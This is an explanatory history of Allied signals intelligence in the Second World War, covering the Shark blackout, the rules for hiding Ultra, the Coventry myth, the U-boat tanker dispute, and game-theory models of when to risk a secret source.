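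The remedy was the four-wheel bombe, a machine that made the codebreakers less dependent on captured books. Joseph Desch, an engineer at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, designed the American version, and some 600 women and 200 men of the US Navy helped build it. Alan Turing inspected the project in December 1942 and was not greatly impressed. The first British four-wheel bombes went into service in June 1943 and the American ones in August. Some July and August keys still took up to 26 days to solve, but from September the codebreakers usually broke Shark within 24 hours. By mid-November the US Navy had fifty bombes running, and they were more reliable than the British model. At the end of the year OP-20-G in Washington took over the work on Shark.

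The worst of the fighting in the Atlantic was over before any four-wheel bombe was in service. Dönitz had begun withdrawing his boats from the North Atlantic on 22 May 1943.

### How many ships did the blackout cost?

Shipping losses clearly rose steeply in 1942, even though the available figures mix tons with numbers of ships. The Naval Historical Review puts total sinkings during the blackout at more than four million tons.

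| Period | Atlantic U-boat messages | Allied shipping losses |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 1941 | Not readable in time until June | 282,000 tons a month (Hinsley) |
| July to December 1941 | Readable | 120,000 tons a month (Hinsley) |
| January to March 1942 | Unreadable from 1 February | 216 ships off the US East Coast alone (Wilcox) |
| June, July and August 1942 | Unreadable | 129, 136 and 117 ships (Naval Historical Review) |
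| Mid-December 1942 to February 1943 | Readable, often late | A "marked slump" (Hinsley) |
| March 1943 | Lost for about nine days | Near the level that would have disrupted Britain's supply line (Hinsley) |
| May 1943 | Readable on most days | 50 ships (Wilcox) |

The intelligence blackout does not explain the whole rise in sinkings, because the U-boats' successes off the American coast began in January 1942, when Bletchley was still reading their messages with little delay. Merchant ships there sailed alone, and at night the lights of coastal cities made them visible to submarines further out. The United States did not begin to organize convoys or black out the coast until May. Decrypts might have helped patrols hunt the U-boats, but the Admiralty had mainly used them to reroute convoys, which that coast did not yet have.

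The scale of the losses supports the same conclusion. Hinsley's estimates for 1941 imply an average ship of about 4,300 tons. At that size, the Allies lost roughly 550,000 tons a month in the summer of 1942, nearly twice the rate of early 1941, when Bletchley could not read naval Enigma in time either. The comparison is rough, because Hinsley counts only sinkings by U-boats and the Review's totals may include other causes. Losing Ultra could return the Allies to their position of early 1941, but it cannot by itself explain losses so much worse. By the summer of 1942, Dönitz also had more boats and easier targets, and his navy's codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher.

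The evidence that the blackout increased shipping losses is much stronger for the autumn. Losses rose enormously when the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes, and Hinsley attributes this to the unreadable key. Bletchley broke the key in December, and sinkings fell until the end of February even though the number of U-boats on patrol kept growing. Winter gales may account for part of the decline, since they make it hard for submarines to find and attack ships.

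Erskine estimates that Shark decrypts probably helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943, or 250,000 to 375,000 tons a month. If decrypts could have saved as much each month from the start of September to 13 December, the Allies lost about 0.9 to 1.3 million tons on the convoy routes because of the blackout, between a fifth and a third of the four million. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Erskine calls a similar estimate for 1941 "over-simplistic", and nobody knows how many of the autumn convoys would have found a clear route.

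By March 1943 convoys often had no clear route. Hinsley blames that month's losses on the number of U-boats, which made it impossible to steer around them, rather than on the nine days when the Allies could not read Shark. The Allies recovered by fighting the U-boats near the convoys, with long-range aircraft over the middle of the ocean, better radar, direction finders on the escort ships and small aircraft carriers. Ultra made all of these more effective, and in May the Allies sank 41 U-boats.

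## How could the Allies act on the secret without giving it away?

Whenever the Allies rerouted a convoy or sank a ship because of a decrypt, the enemy could notice and wonder how they had known. The British therefore let very few people see Ultra, and forbade those few to attack a target unless the enemy would have some other explanation. These precautions delayed the Allies and made them miss some opportunities, but the most famous supposed example, that the British let Coventry be bombed to protect the secret, is a myth.

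### Boniface and the liaison units

At first the British had no safe way to get Ultra to field headquarters. Frederick Winterbotham, an RAF officer in MI6, Britain's secret intelligence service, organized special liaison units to deliver it. Each unit had a handful of RAF officers and sergeants, with army radio operators, who worked at a headquarters but apart from its staff. They received Ultra by radio from Britain and deciphered it themselves, so the headquarters' own signallers never handled the text. One of the officers took the message to the commander, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. The officers held low ranks so that they would attract little attention. By the end of the war about forty units were serving commands around the world.

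These officers also had to stop generals from misusing what they read. Under the 1943 agreement between the British and the U.S. War Department, the head of a unit could advise the commander-in-chief directly on using the intelligence safely. If the commander-in-chief was an American, an American officer trained at Bletchley joined the unit. In the Pacific and Asia, the U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) required a general to apply to Washington or London through the unit, giving his reasons, before he could add anyone to the list.

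At first the British hid the source even from many readers of the reports. They attributed the information to an imaginary spy, Boniface, who supposedly had a network of agents all over Germany. If a report leaked, the Germans would look for traitors. But an officer who believed in Boniface would trust the reports only as far as he trusted spies. Under the later rules, recipients learned the source before they saw any Ultra, and the British regulations assured them that it was reliable enough to act on.

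The British continued to cite invented informants when they passed intelligence to the Soviet Union. A week after Germany invaded in June 1941, they began sending Moscow summaries of what they had deciphered. Hinsley recalled in a 1993 talk at Cambridge that they would tell the Russians, for example, that senior German officers were leaking the news through Switzerland.

### What a recipient could and could not do

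In an army or air force command, the British rules of 1943 allowed only four people to see Ultra: the commander, his personal representative, and his senior intelligence and operations officers. The slightly longer American list of 1944 included the chief of staff and the deputies. The American rules required each recipient to sign a form before he saw any Ultra, and another when he left his post and lost access. After that, his superiors were supposed to keep him out of any job in which the enemy might capture him. Recipients normally read Ultra in a room reserved for it. They could not take a message outside the headquarters or mention its contents in a war diary, and it had to be burned as soon as they had acted on it.

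Subordinate commanders still needed orders, so their superiors had to disguise what they knew. An order based on Ultra could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name an enemy ship. A wartime instruction released by NSA shows how officers disguised information from intercepted field messages, a less secret source. If an intercept revealed that an enemy unit had postponed its attack for two hours, a commander who wanted to warn his troops in that area could tell them that air reconnaissance had seen a considerable concentration of the enemy. The instruction also banned phrases such as "reliable source", because the enemy had worked out what they meant.

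Briefing pilots required special care because they were often captured. Officers could tell them only details that they needed for the attack and that a reconnaissance flight might have supplied.

The most important British rule was that nobody could attack a particular ship or place revealed by Ultra unless there had also been reconnaissance. Under the regulations, "a momentary tactical advantage is not sufficient ground for taking any risk". By 1944 the American version also allowed "other suitable camouflage measures" instead of reconnaissance.

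Some American officers thought the British wording too strict. A paper from STANCICC (1946), the committee that coordinated American signals intelligence after the war, includes an argument for relaxing it. An officer often cannot know in advance whether an advantage will be momentary, and a small success may have large strategic consequences. An existing American rule started from the point that intelligence is not fully effective unless someone uses it, and told the officer to weigh the gain against the danger to the source. (How to weigh them is the subject of the next section.)

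### Cover flights in the Mediterranean

Before the battle of Matapan in March 1941, decrypts gave the British fleet at Alexandria an early start. Hinsley points out that a fleet cannot cover 750 or 1,000 miles of the Mediterranean without some notice. The early start therefore needed an explanation that would not reveal the codebreaking. Popular accounts say the British provided one by sending a flying boat for the Italians to see, but Hinsley mentions only the decrypts when he describes the battle.

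The evidence for cover flights is better in the campaign against Rommel's supply ships. The British knew from decrypts which ships were about to leave for North Africa, and when. Staff officers in Cairo, and later in Algiers, chose which to attack. If seventeen ships were sailing, they might pick five to sink first. They then sent an aircraft or a submarine to meet the chosen ship, without telling the crew why. The attack began only after the crew had radioed a sighting report, which the Germans and Italians intercepted. Hinsley says that the British followed this procedure for every ship they sank.

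The Allies also sent two or three extra search flights to other areas each time, so that their own airmen would not notice that one search always succeeded.

According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. He gave these figures in a talk fifty years later without citing an enemy document, and Malta sometimes had more aircraft, so the figures are best read as an illustration. But the mistake is plausible, because a staff that sees a reconnaissance plane before nearly every attack has good reason to think its enemy has many of them.

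The British did not always have time to arrange a sighting before an attack. In a well-known story, five ships left Naples at a critical moment in the African fighting, and Churchill supposedly approved an attack without one. All five ships sank. The British then radioed congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, hoping the Germans would read the message. Some versions add that the Germans read it and believed it, but there is little evidence for this.

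### Why avoiding the enemy was safer than attacking him

The risk depended on what the enemy could observe afterwards.

| Use of a decrypt | What the enemy could notice | Usual cover |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a campaign around known enemy strength | Very little | None needed |
| Steering a convoy around U-boats | U-boats find fewer convoys | Rumours of powerful radar |
| Sinking a supply ship | An attack soon after it sails | An aircraft or submarine that sights it first |
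| Attacking a secret meeting in mid-ocean | Enemies arriving at a place named only by radio | Carrier patrols, direction finding |

U-boat crews in the Atlantic saw an empty sea on most days, so diverting any one convoy away from them carried almost no risk of exposing the secret. But the effects of repeated diversions accumulated, and the Germans were sighting fewer and fewer convoys even as they had more and more boats at sea. Hinsley thinks this is why they became more suspicious about the Atlantic than about any other theatre.

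The British could not use a reconnaissance flight to explain why a convoy had failed to appear, so they spread a story about radar. They instructed their airmen, if captured, to tell German interrogators that British radar could detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also let prisoners from sunken U-boats write home from the camps. German officers who questioned whether Enigma was safe could then blame radar instead.

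### The supply ships of June 1941

A cover flight could explain the loss of one ship, but the loss of a whole group was harder to explain. The British faced this problem in June 1941, soon after they began reading naval Enigma with little delay. The German navy had stationed supply ships in the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck*, which the British had sunk in May. The British planned to leave two of these ships alone to avoid making the Germans suspicious, and rounded up the others. According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, British forces then attacked those two by accident.

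The secrecy rules made such an accident hard to prevent. A captain who came across a German supply ship had every reason to attack it. The Admiralty could have ordered him to leave certain ships alone, but he and his officers would have wondered why.

Although the British had exposed the source much more than they intended, Bletchley kept reading the U-boats' messages until the fourth wheel came into use the following February. But the accident alarmed the British, and according to the same article, they still had it in mind when the Americans proposed a similar operation two years later.

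### The dispute over the U-boat tankers

From March 1942 the German navy refuelled U-boats at sea from large submarine tankers, which crews called milch cows. Each carried 400 tons of fuel. A U-boat averaged 41 days at sea without refuelling, 62 days with one refuelling and up to 81 with two, so sinking one tanker shortened the patrols of many other boats. By May 1943 the tankers had refuelled U-boats 390 times.

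The tankers kept radio silence and met the other boats far from the convoy routes. But U-boat Command had to tell both boats by radio where to meet, and once the Allies could read those orders again, they sometimes knew the place and time. Attacking there put the secret at serious risk, because the Germans would find it hard to believe that a destroyer had reached a remote point in the Atlantic on the right evening by luck.

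Carelessness had already made the British nervous. In four cases, British messages had repeated decrypts almost word for word. In March 1943 the codebreakers read a German message about British warships in the Mediterranean. The ships had turned up where they would have met a convoy bound for North Africa if it had been on time, and the German navy found this suspicious. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, reprimanded the Mediterranean commander. Churchill threatened to withhold Ultra unless commanders "used [it] only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged".

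In April the Americans proposed using decrypts to attack the tankers at their meeting places. Pound refused. He wrote to Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, that he was sure shipping losses would rise "by anything from 50 to 100%" if Ultra failed at that moment. The refusal probably made little difference at first, because Allied aircraft could not reach the meeting places and warships had to stay near the convoys.

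By June Dönitz had withdrawn most of his boats from the North Atlantic, so a blackout would have cost fewer ships. The Americans also had small aircraft carriers that could search the middle of the ocean. On 12 June aircraft from the carrier *Bogue*, guided by decrypts and direction finding, sank U-118, a minelayer serving as a tanker. Later decrypts revealed how badly the loss had upset German plans. The British now agreed to the American proposal, because an aircraft on patrol gave the Germans a believable explanation for the discovery.

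The pursuit of another tanker, U-117, shows how the Americans hid the source from their own ships. On 1 August the navy's codebreakers in Washington read an order for U-66 to meet the tanker two days later. The next day naval headquarters told ships at sea that several U-boats were near the meeting place, without saying how it knew. A day later it repeated the position and attributed it to "recent DFs", meaning direction-finding bearings. Aircraft from the carrier *Card* found U-66 on 3 August and damaged it, but it escaped. On 7 August they caught the two boats joined by a fuel hose and sank the tanker, about 43 miles from the position that headquarters had sent the *Card* the previous day.

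By October the Admiralty itself was asking the Americans to attack a refuelling near the Azores. At the end of that month, Dönitz had one tanker left of the ten he had in the spring.

Ultra deserves less credit for sinking the U-boat tankers than it usually gets. The naval historian Clay Blair, quoted in *WWII Myths* (2012), calls the usual story a myth, citing a secret American study of 1952 that found decrypts had helped to sink only two of the nine tankers lost that summer. Blair writes that aircraft over the Bay of Biscay and from American carriers sank most of the others, largely because Dönitz had ordered his boats to stay on the surface and fight. *Weapons and Warfare* credits carrier aircraft "aided by ULTRA" with five tankers and reserve tankers between June and August. The counts may differ because the two sources define help differently. But the article also records that, of five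 supply submarines sent out in late July, three were sunk in the Bay of Biscay and a fourth near the Faeroes, well away from any meeting place, which supports Blair's general point.

If Blair is right, the Americans risked the source for fewer sinkings than they claimed. But the risk was also smaller than it looked, because the Germans were losing so many tankers to ordinary air patrols that one more loss to an aircraft did not stand out.

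### Did Churchill let Coventry burn?

German bombers attacked Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, killing 507 civilians and seriously injuring 420 (International Churchill Society, 2012). In 1974 Winterbotham, who had organized the liaison units, published *The Ultra Secret*. He claimed that a decrypt had arrived at three o'clock that afternoon, that "Coventry was spelt out" in it instead of a code name (quoted in Traces of Evil, *Did Churchill have prior knowledge that Coventry was going to be bombed?*), and that he had telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries. His account gave rise to the story that Churchill could have saved people in the city but let it burn to protect Ultra.

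Two other books of the 1970s told similar stories, but *Myth* (McIver, 2002) shows that the three accounts disagree. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two days' warning. William Stevenson wrote that the spymaster William Stephenson advised Churchill to do nothing to protect the city. Winterbotham wrote entirely from memory.

The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* contains the Air Staff's account of the warning. On 11 November the Air Staff learned that a German prisoner had told his room-mate about a colossal raid planned for the full moon, between the 15th and the 20th, and that he thought the targets would be Coventry and Birmingham. The same day, "another source" reported a gigantic raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. McIver identifies this source as a decrypt, so the Air Staff followed the practice of disguising Ultra even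 in a secret note. By the next day air intelligence expected a three-phase attack that would draw on about 1,800 aircraft and use radio beams to guide the bombers, with three possible target areas.

At 3 a.m. on 14 November the Air Staff issued orders for Cold Water, a plan to counter the attack. The RAF was to jam the beams and bomb their transmitters, attack the German airfields, concentrate fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders, and bomb a German city in return. These measures failed to protect Coventry, but nobody held back in order to hide that Britain knew a raid was coming.

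The messages about Moonlight Sonata gave no clue to the bombers' destination, but other intelligence did. Churchill's defenders sometimes overstate their case, as when the International Churchill Society (2013) writes that the decrypts gave no clue. The prisoner had named Coventry, and according to McIver, early on 12 November the Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones received a decrypt about a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and the Air Ministry did not connect the two. A captured map marked four target areas in the south of England, and as late as the morning of 14 November the ministry expected an attack on London. The Moonlight Sonata decrypt also contained the word "Corn", which Cave Brown later took as the code name for Coventry. Jones thought it described the look of a jammed radar screen. The analysts can fairly be criticised for failing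 to identify the target after two reports had named Coventry, but that is not the criticism Winterbotham made.

Churchill's movements that afternoon fit the mistaken forecast. He set out for a country house in Oxfordshire, read the intelligence in the car and told the driver to turn back. He sent the women on his staff home before dark and two of his secretaries to a deep shelter. Then he went up to the Air Ministry roof to watch for a raid on London, which never came. The account comes from his private secretaries John Colville and John Martin, who were loyal to him and published it decades later. But Colville also quoted his diary for that afternoon, where he wrote of the raid that "its exact destination the Air Ministry find it difficult to determine". Jones received the same decrypts as Winterbotham and said the three o'clock message never existed.

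The British identified Coventry as the target late on the afternoon of the raid, when they detected German radio beams pointing at the city. They could have attributed any warning to the beams without mentioning Enigma, so Churchill did not have to choose between protecting Coventry and protecting the source.

The story that Coventry was sacrificed to protect the secret still circulates. *History detective*, in The Week, judges it untrue but reports that people at the top of the intelligence world have repeated it. Thompson (2025), in *City sacrificed 'simply not true'*, was still rebutting it in the *Coventry Telegraph* on the 85th anniversary of the raid. The story probably lasts because it describes a dilemma that a government with such a secret seems bound to have faced.

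### Who went without

The better-documented harms of secrecy were delay and ignorance on the Allied side. Keeping the work on Enigma in Britain reduced the risk of capture, but commanders abroad waited longer for the results. In July 1942, with Rommel close to Cairo, the authorities allowed codebreakers in Egypt to decipher one valuable German key on the spot, which Hinsley calls one of the rare exceptions to the wartime rules. Bletchley had been breaking that key since early June, so the British took about five weeks to make the exception, during a desperate campaign.

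Air Marshal Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers, was not on the Ultra list. He received some information from Enigma without knowing its source. When his superiors told him in 1944 to bomb oil plants, he dismissed the idea as a "panacea". The historian Frederick Taylor argues that this was partly because Harris did not know his superiors were using secret German reports to judge how much the oil attacks hurt. Harris was so committed to bombing cities that he might have resisted anyway, but his superiors could not show him the best evidence against his view.

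Allies outside the Anglo-American partnership received less of this intelligence. American commanders did not give decrypts to the French units fighting under them in 1944 and 1945, though they sometimes passed on the contents in disguised form. A later American review, released by the NSA, concluded that this had not particularly handicapped the French, because the American officers directing them saw the decrypts.

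The Soviet Union had more at stake, but the British limited what they sent it because they knew from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. If Moscow repeated a decrypt to its own generals, the Germans could learn the secret. Churchill wanted to take the risk and send more, while the officials responsible for Ultra wanted to send less. The British also briefly suspended their summaries to Moscow when the Russians were being difficult. Nobody can say how many Soviet soldiers the withheld material might have saved. Hinsley insists that the British tried to give Moscow early notice of every important development, including the main facts about the German attack at Kursk in 1943.

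The same caution applied to the Allies' own ciphers. Under the 1943 agreement, Britain and the United States promised to warn each other at once if either learned that the enemy had broken a cipher the other was using. But they also agreed to consider any response carefully, because if they had learned of the danger from a decrypt, the Germans might infer from a sudden change of cipher that their own messages were being read.

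## When is it rational to risk a secret source?

A commander who acted on a decrypt gained an immediate advantage but risked losing the Allies' source. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) identified the same problem with spies, double agents, new weapons and cracked codes. Using one of these to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so a government has to decide which occasions are important enough to justify the risk.

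Axelrod began with a game of dice. The results he gives fit rules under which the player has a resource he can use only once. He loses the number rolled, in dollars, each time he lets a roll pass, and wins twice the number rolled when he uses the resource. If he uses it on the first roll, he wins $7 on average. If he waits for a 3 or higher, he wins $8.25 on average, which is the best he can do. If he holds out for a 6, he waits too long and loses $3 on average, because he typically lets five lower rolls pass first.

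### The value of a source

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers. An attacker who knows of a flaw is in much the same position as a codebreaker, since the enemy can repair it as soon as he notices it, and may repair it by chance even if nobody exploits it. The model has four quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the source will still work next period if its owner uses it now.
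- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if he does not.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain now.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the source.

The owner knows the stakes today, s, but for the future he knows only how likely each level is. Let V be the value of the source and G(T) the average gain on the occasions when he uses it. If the stakes reach the threshold, he gains G(T) and keeps the source with probability S. Otherwise he gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. Therefore

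V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV,

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev use a die roll to set the stakes in each period. Suppose P is 0.8, w is 0.9 and S is 0.4, so that using the source halves its chance of survival. An owner who waits for a 3 or higher acts on two-thirds of the rolls and gains 4.5 on average when he does. The top line of the formula is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the bottom line is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the source is worth 5.77. The table compares this with other thresholds and also covers a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Axelrod and Iliev describe this second die but give no figures for it, and the values in the table come from the same formula.

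| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Faces pay 1 to 6, S = 0.4 | Faces pay 1 to 6, S = 0.7 | Faces pay 1 to 32, S = 0.4 | Faces pay 1 to 32, S = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 9.46 | 16.41 | 28.38 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 9.39 | 17.82 | 29.11 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 8.82 | 19.23 | 29.41 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 7.69 | 20.29 | 28.72 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 5.91 | 20.00 | 25.81 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 3.39 | 15.69 | 18.08 |

With an ordinary die, raising S from 0.4 to 0.7, as good cover might, lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. The owner should then use the source every time, and its value rises from 5.77 to 9.46. Rare but very large stakes are a reason to wait. With the steeper stakes and S at 0.4, the owner should wait for the fourth face, which is worth 8.

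A simpler rule explains all four columns. Using the source now brings s + wSV, and waiting brings wPV, so the owner should act whenever

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from acting, which is the extra risk to the source multiplied by the source's value. In the first column it is 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a 2 is just too low to justify acting and a 3 is enough. With better cover it falls to 0.09 × 9.46, or about 0.9, so even a 1 is enough. With the steeper payoffs and S at 0.4, it is about 7.3.

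Greater persistence, unlike greater stealth, makes it rational to wait for higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev also varied persistence (P), keeping stealth (S) at half of P. At a persistence of 0.1, the owner should act on any roll, since he will probably lose the source anyway. At a persistence of 1, he should wait for a 4. Enigma's persistence was somewhere in between, since a routine change of codebook could shut Bletchley out even if the Allies used the decrypts sparingly.

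Axelrod and Iliev conclude that if the stakes never change, the owner should use the source at once and for as long as it lasts, because there will be no better occasion to wait for. Steering Atlantic convoys came fairly close to this case. Convoys sailed every week, and the Admiralty had little reason to sacrifice one to protect another much like it.

### Objections to the threshold

Axelrod and Iliev tested their model on four modern cases. In one, China halted exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, in September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But importing countries then invested in other suppliers, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China acted too early, because its hold on the market would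 probably have lasted for years if it had not halted exports.

Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate the stakes, stealth and persistence themselves, after the event, so these cases are a weak test of their model. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, explain the same cases with a different model. They object that "stakes" is too vague to guide anyone, since politicians in a tense situation always think the stakes are high, and that Axelrod and Iliev leave out the damage that follows discovery, such as Germany's anger when it found that someone had tapped Chancellor Merkel's phone. Their own model subtracts such losses. They prove that if gains and losses are constant or fade at a fixed rate, the owner should act either immediately or never. When they let the gains rise and fall at random, a later date was often best, but they chose the best date in each simulated run after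 seeing how the run had turned out, which no commander can do.

Wartime codebreakers also faced a loss that a fixed V leaves out. An enemy who discovered they were reading his messages could keep using the cipher and send false messages. The codebreakers would then have been worse off than if they had never broken the cipher, at least until they noticed the deception.

Of Paulson and Griffin's objections, the most important for the war is that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes in each period as independent, although they acknowledge that this may not suit short intervals. The Allies knew long in advance that they would invade France, and could hold double agents back for it. As such an event approaches, the owner should become more reluctant to risk a source that would help with it, and less reluctant afterwards, so a single fixed threshold cannot describe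 when to risk the source.

### An opponent who learns from your moves

A real opponent watches what the other side does and draws conclusions, whereas in the threshold model the enemy either discovers the source or does not. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a theory of this in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Jacquemet and Koessler, *Using or Hiding Private Information*, 2011). One situation it covers is a conflict in which one side may be able to understand the other's communications (Renault, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, 2008).

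In their simplest game, chance selects one of two situations, A or B, with equal probability, and it stays the same for every round. Only the informed player knows which it is. In each round he chooses Top or Bottom while his opponent chooses Left or Right, and then each sees what the other chose. The opponent pays him these amounts:

| | A, Left | A, Right | B, Left | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
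| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one round, the informed player should choose Top in A and Bottom in B. His opponent can only guess, so he earns 1/2 on average. If the game continues, that choice reveals the situation, so from the second round on the opponent chooses Right in A and Left in B, and the informed player earns nothing. If he instead ignores what he knows and tosses a coin each time, his opponent learns nothing and he earns an average of 1/4 in every round. The two strategies have earned the same after two rounds, and ignoring the information is better from the third round on. In a game of exactly three rounds, he does best to toss a coin twice and use his knowledge in the last round, because his opponent then has no later round in which to exploit what he learns.

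Aumann and Maschler found the best strategy for any long game of this type. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to A, and let u(p) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round if he ignores his information. In the game above, u(p) = p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

The informed player can shift his opponent's belief by letting his choices depend partly on the truth. An opponent who knows his strategy and reasons correctly will on average end up with the belief he started with, so any chance of a rise in p must be balanced by a chance of a fall. Revealing information therefore replaces u(p) with an average of u at higher and lower beliefs. This average lies on the straight line joining two points of the curve. If the curve is dome-shaped, every such line lies below it, and the informed player should reveal nothing. If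 the curve sags between two points, the line joining them lies above it, and he gains by revealing enough to move the belief to one of them.

The theorem is that in a long game he can secure exactly cav u(p), the height at p of the lowest curve that is nowhere below u and never dips below a straight line joining two of its points (the concavification of u). He cannot do better because his opponent's belief eventually stops changing much. From then on he reveals almost nothing and earns no more than u at that belief.

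In another of Renault's examples, the opponent has a third option, and the informed player earns nothing in the long run whether he ignores his information or uses it fully. He can earn 1 per round by choosing at random between Top and Bottom at the start and keeping that choice for the whole game. In A he chooses Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in B he reverses the odds. An opponent who sees Top then believes in A with probability 3/4. He is not certain enough to risk the reply that is perfect in A, because he would lose 4 in every round if the truth were B.

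*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends the theorem to other payoffs that depend only on the long run. It shows that the informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the start, and can then ignore whatever else he knows. The situation in these games never changes, but each day's decrypts contain new facts, so an army that used decrypts this way would give up most of their value.

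### Can people ignore what they know?

Jacquemet and Koessler tested the theory with volunteers in Strasbourg in June 2007. They used three games: one in which the informed player should hide his information, one in which he should use part of it and one in which he should use all of it. In the first, they multiplied the payoffs in the table above by ten and gave the opponent whatever remained of the ten points. Each pair played 20 games, four of each length from one to five rounds, and kept the same roles throughout. Thirty-three pairs played the game that rewards hiding. In a control version, neither player knew the situation. The experimenters averaged each volunteer's points from three games drawn at random and paid one euro per point.

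The volunteers used their information well in the game that rewards full use, making the choice that fitted the true situation between 94 and 100 percent of the time. They were much worse at hiding it. In the five-round version of the hiding game, the informed player should choose almost at random until the last round, but the volunteers made the revealing choice 58 percent of the time in the first round, then 71, 74 and 85 percent, and 98 percent in the last. In the control version, the corresponding figures stayed near 50 percent.

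Their opponents noticed and took advantage of it, but the information still helped. Over five rounds, the informed players earned 2.65 points per round, less than the 3.07 they would have earned with perfect play but more than the 2.10 that players earned in the control version. They also revealed less when more rounds remained, which is the better strategy in theory.

Students playing five rounds for a few euros made the mistake that the British rules against using Ultra for small gains were meant to prevent. Their behavior is poor evidence of how commanders act in a war, but a general who has just read where the enemy will be tomorrow is probably at least as tempted to use the information as a student with ten points to win.

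### Applying the models to Ultra

The dispute over the U-boat tankers fits the threshold rule well. Between April and June 1943, V fell because the convoys came to depend less on decrypts, and S rose because carrier aircraft offered cover. Acting therefore put less at risk. But nobody involved could measure V or S, and Admiral Pound's forecast of shipping losses was the closest anyone came.

The rule needs correcting because one discovery could lose the Allies their sources on every front, even where nobody had taken a risk. Suppose, with the ordinary die and S at 0.4, that two other commands would also lose sources worth 5.77 each. Their expected loss from each use would then be 0.36 × 11.54, or about 4.2 points. A commander who counts those losses should wait for a 5 rather than act on a 3, as he would if he thought only of his own front. This is a strong argument for strict rules from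 London and Washington rather than leaving the decision to each general.

The British could also raise S by choosing their cover, though this took some time and aircraft. In the same example, cover that raises S from 0.4 to 0.7 is worth having even if it uses up 1.5 points each time, a third of the average gain when the owner waits for a gain of at least 3. When the British used decrypts only to plan a campaign around known enemy strength, S was nearly equal to P, so any benefit justified using them.

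Axelrod and Iliev's constant S is harder to defend, because suspicion accumulates. Invented numbers in Turing's decibans show how. A German officer who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that Enigma is broken starts at about −20 decibans. If a certain kind of attack is twice as likely when Enigma is broken, each one adds 3 decibans, and after seven he will think it more likely than not that Enigma is broken. If a reconnaissance plane always appears first and the ratio falls to 1.1, reaching that point takes 49 attacks. In both cases the first attack is nearly safe and the last is very dangerous, but a commander who considers each attack separately would see no difference.

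The Allies' position was better than Aumann and Maschler's theory suggests, because the theory assumes an opponent who knows that he faces an informed player and examines every move for what it reveals. The German high command had largely ruled out the possibility that the Allies were reading Enigma. In the simplest game, an opponent who is convinced that nobody knows the situation will keep choosing Left and Right at random. The informed player can use his knowledge openly and earn 1/2 on average in every round, twice what he would get by hiding it.

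The informed player can do this safely only if he knows what his opponent believes. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that if he is unsure, the average payoff may not settle at any value, however long the game. The Allies could sometimes read German suspicions in the decrypts themselves. But decrypts showed only what the Germans sent by radio. An inquiry in Berlin conducted on paper and by landline could have concluded that Enigma was insecure without any warning to Bletchley.

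## What did Midway, the Chicago Tribune leak and the killing of Yamamoto show?

The US Navy won the battle of Midway in June 1942 with the help of decrypts from JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code. Three days after the decisive fighting, the Chicago Tribune nearly revealed the codebreaking. In April 1943 American fighters used another decrypt to find and shoot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet. The time and place of the attack were very hard to explain by chance. Japan replaced the books used for JN-25 several times but kept the same basic system until the end of the war.

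### The dispute over "AF"

Commander Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers at Station Hypo in Pearl Harbor could read only part of JN-25. In a message quoted in *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 1993), Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told Washington on 26 May 1942 that the Americans were picking up 60 percent of the messages they could have intercepted and decoding 40 percent of those. They were therefore decoding 24 percent of the total.

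Even so, the codebreakers learned a great deal. On 13 May they translated a request from a Japanese ship for charts of the Hawaiian Islands and part of Alaska. Five days later they had a message in which Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the Japanese carriers and was planning to attack from the northwest, asked for weather reports. Related messages placed the launching point fifty miles northwest of "AF".

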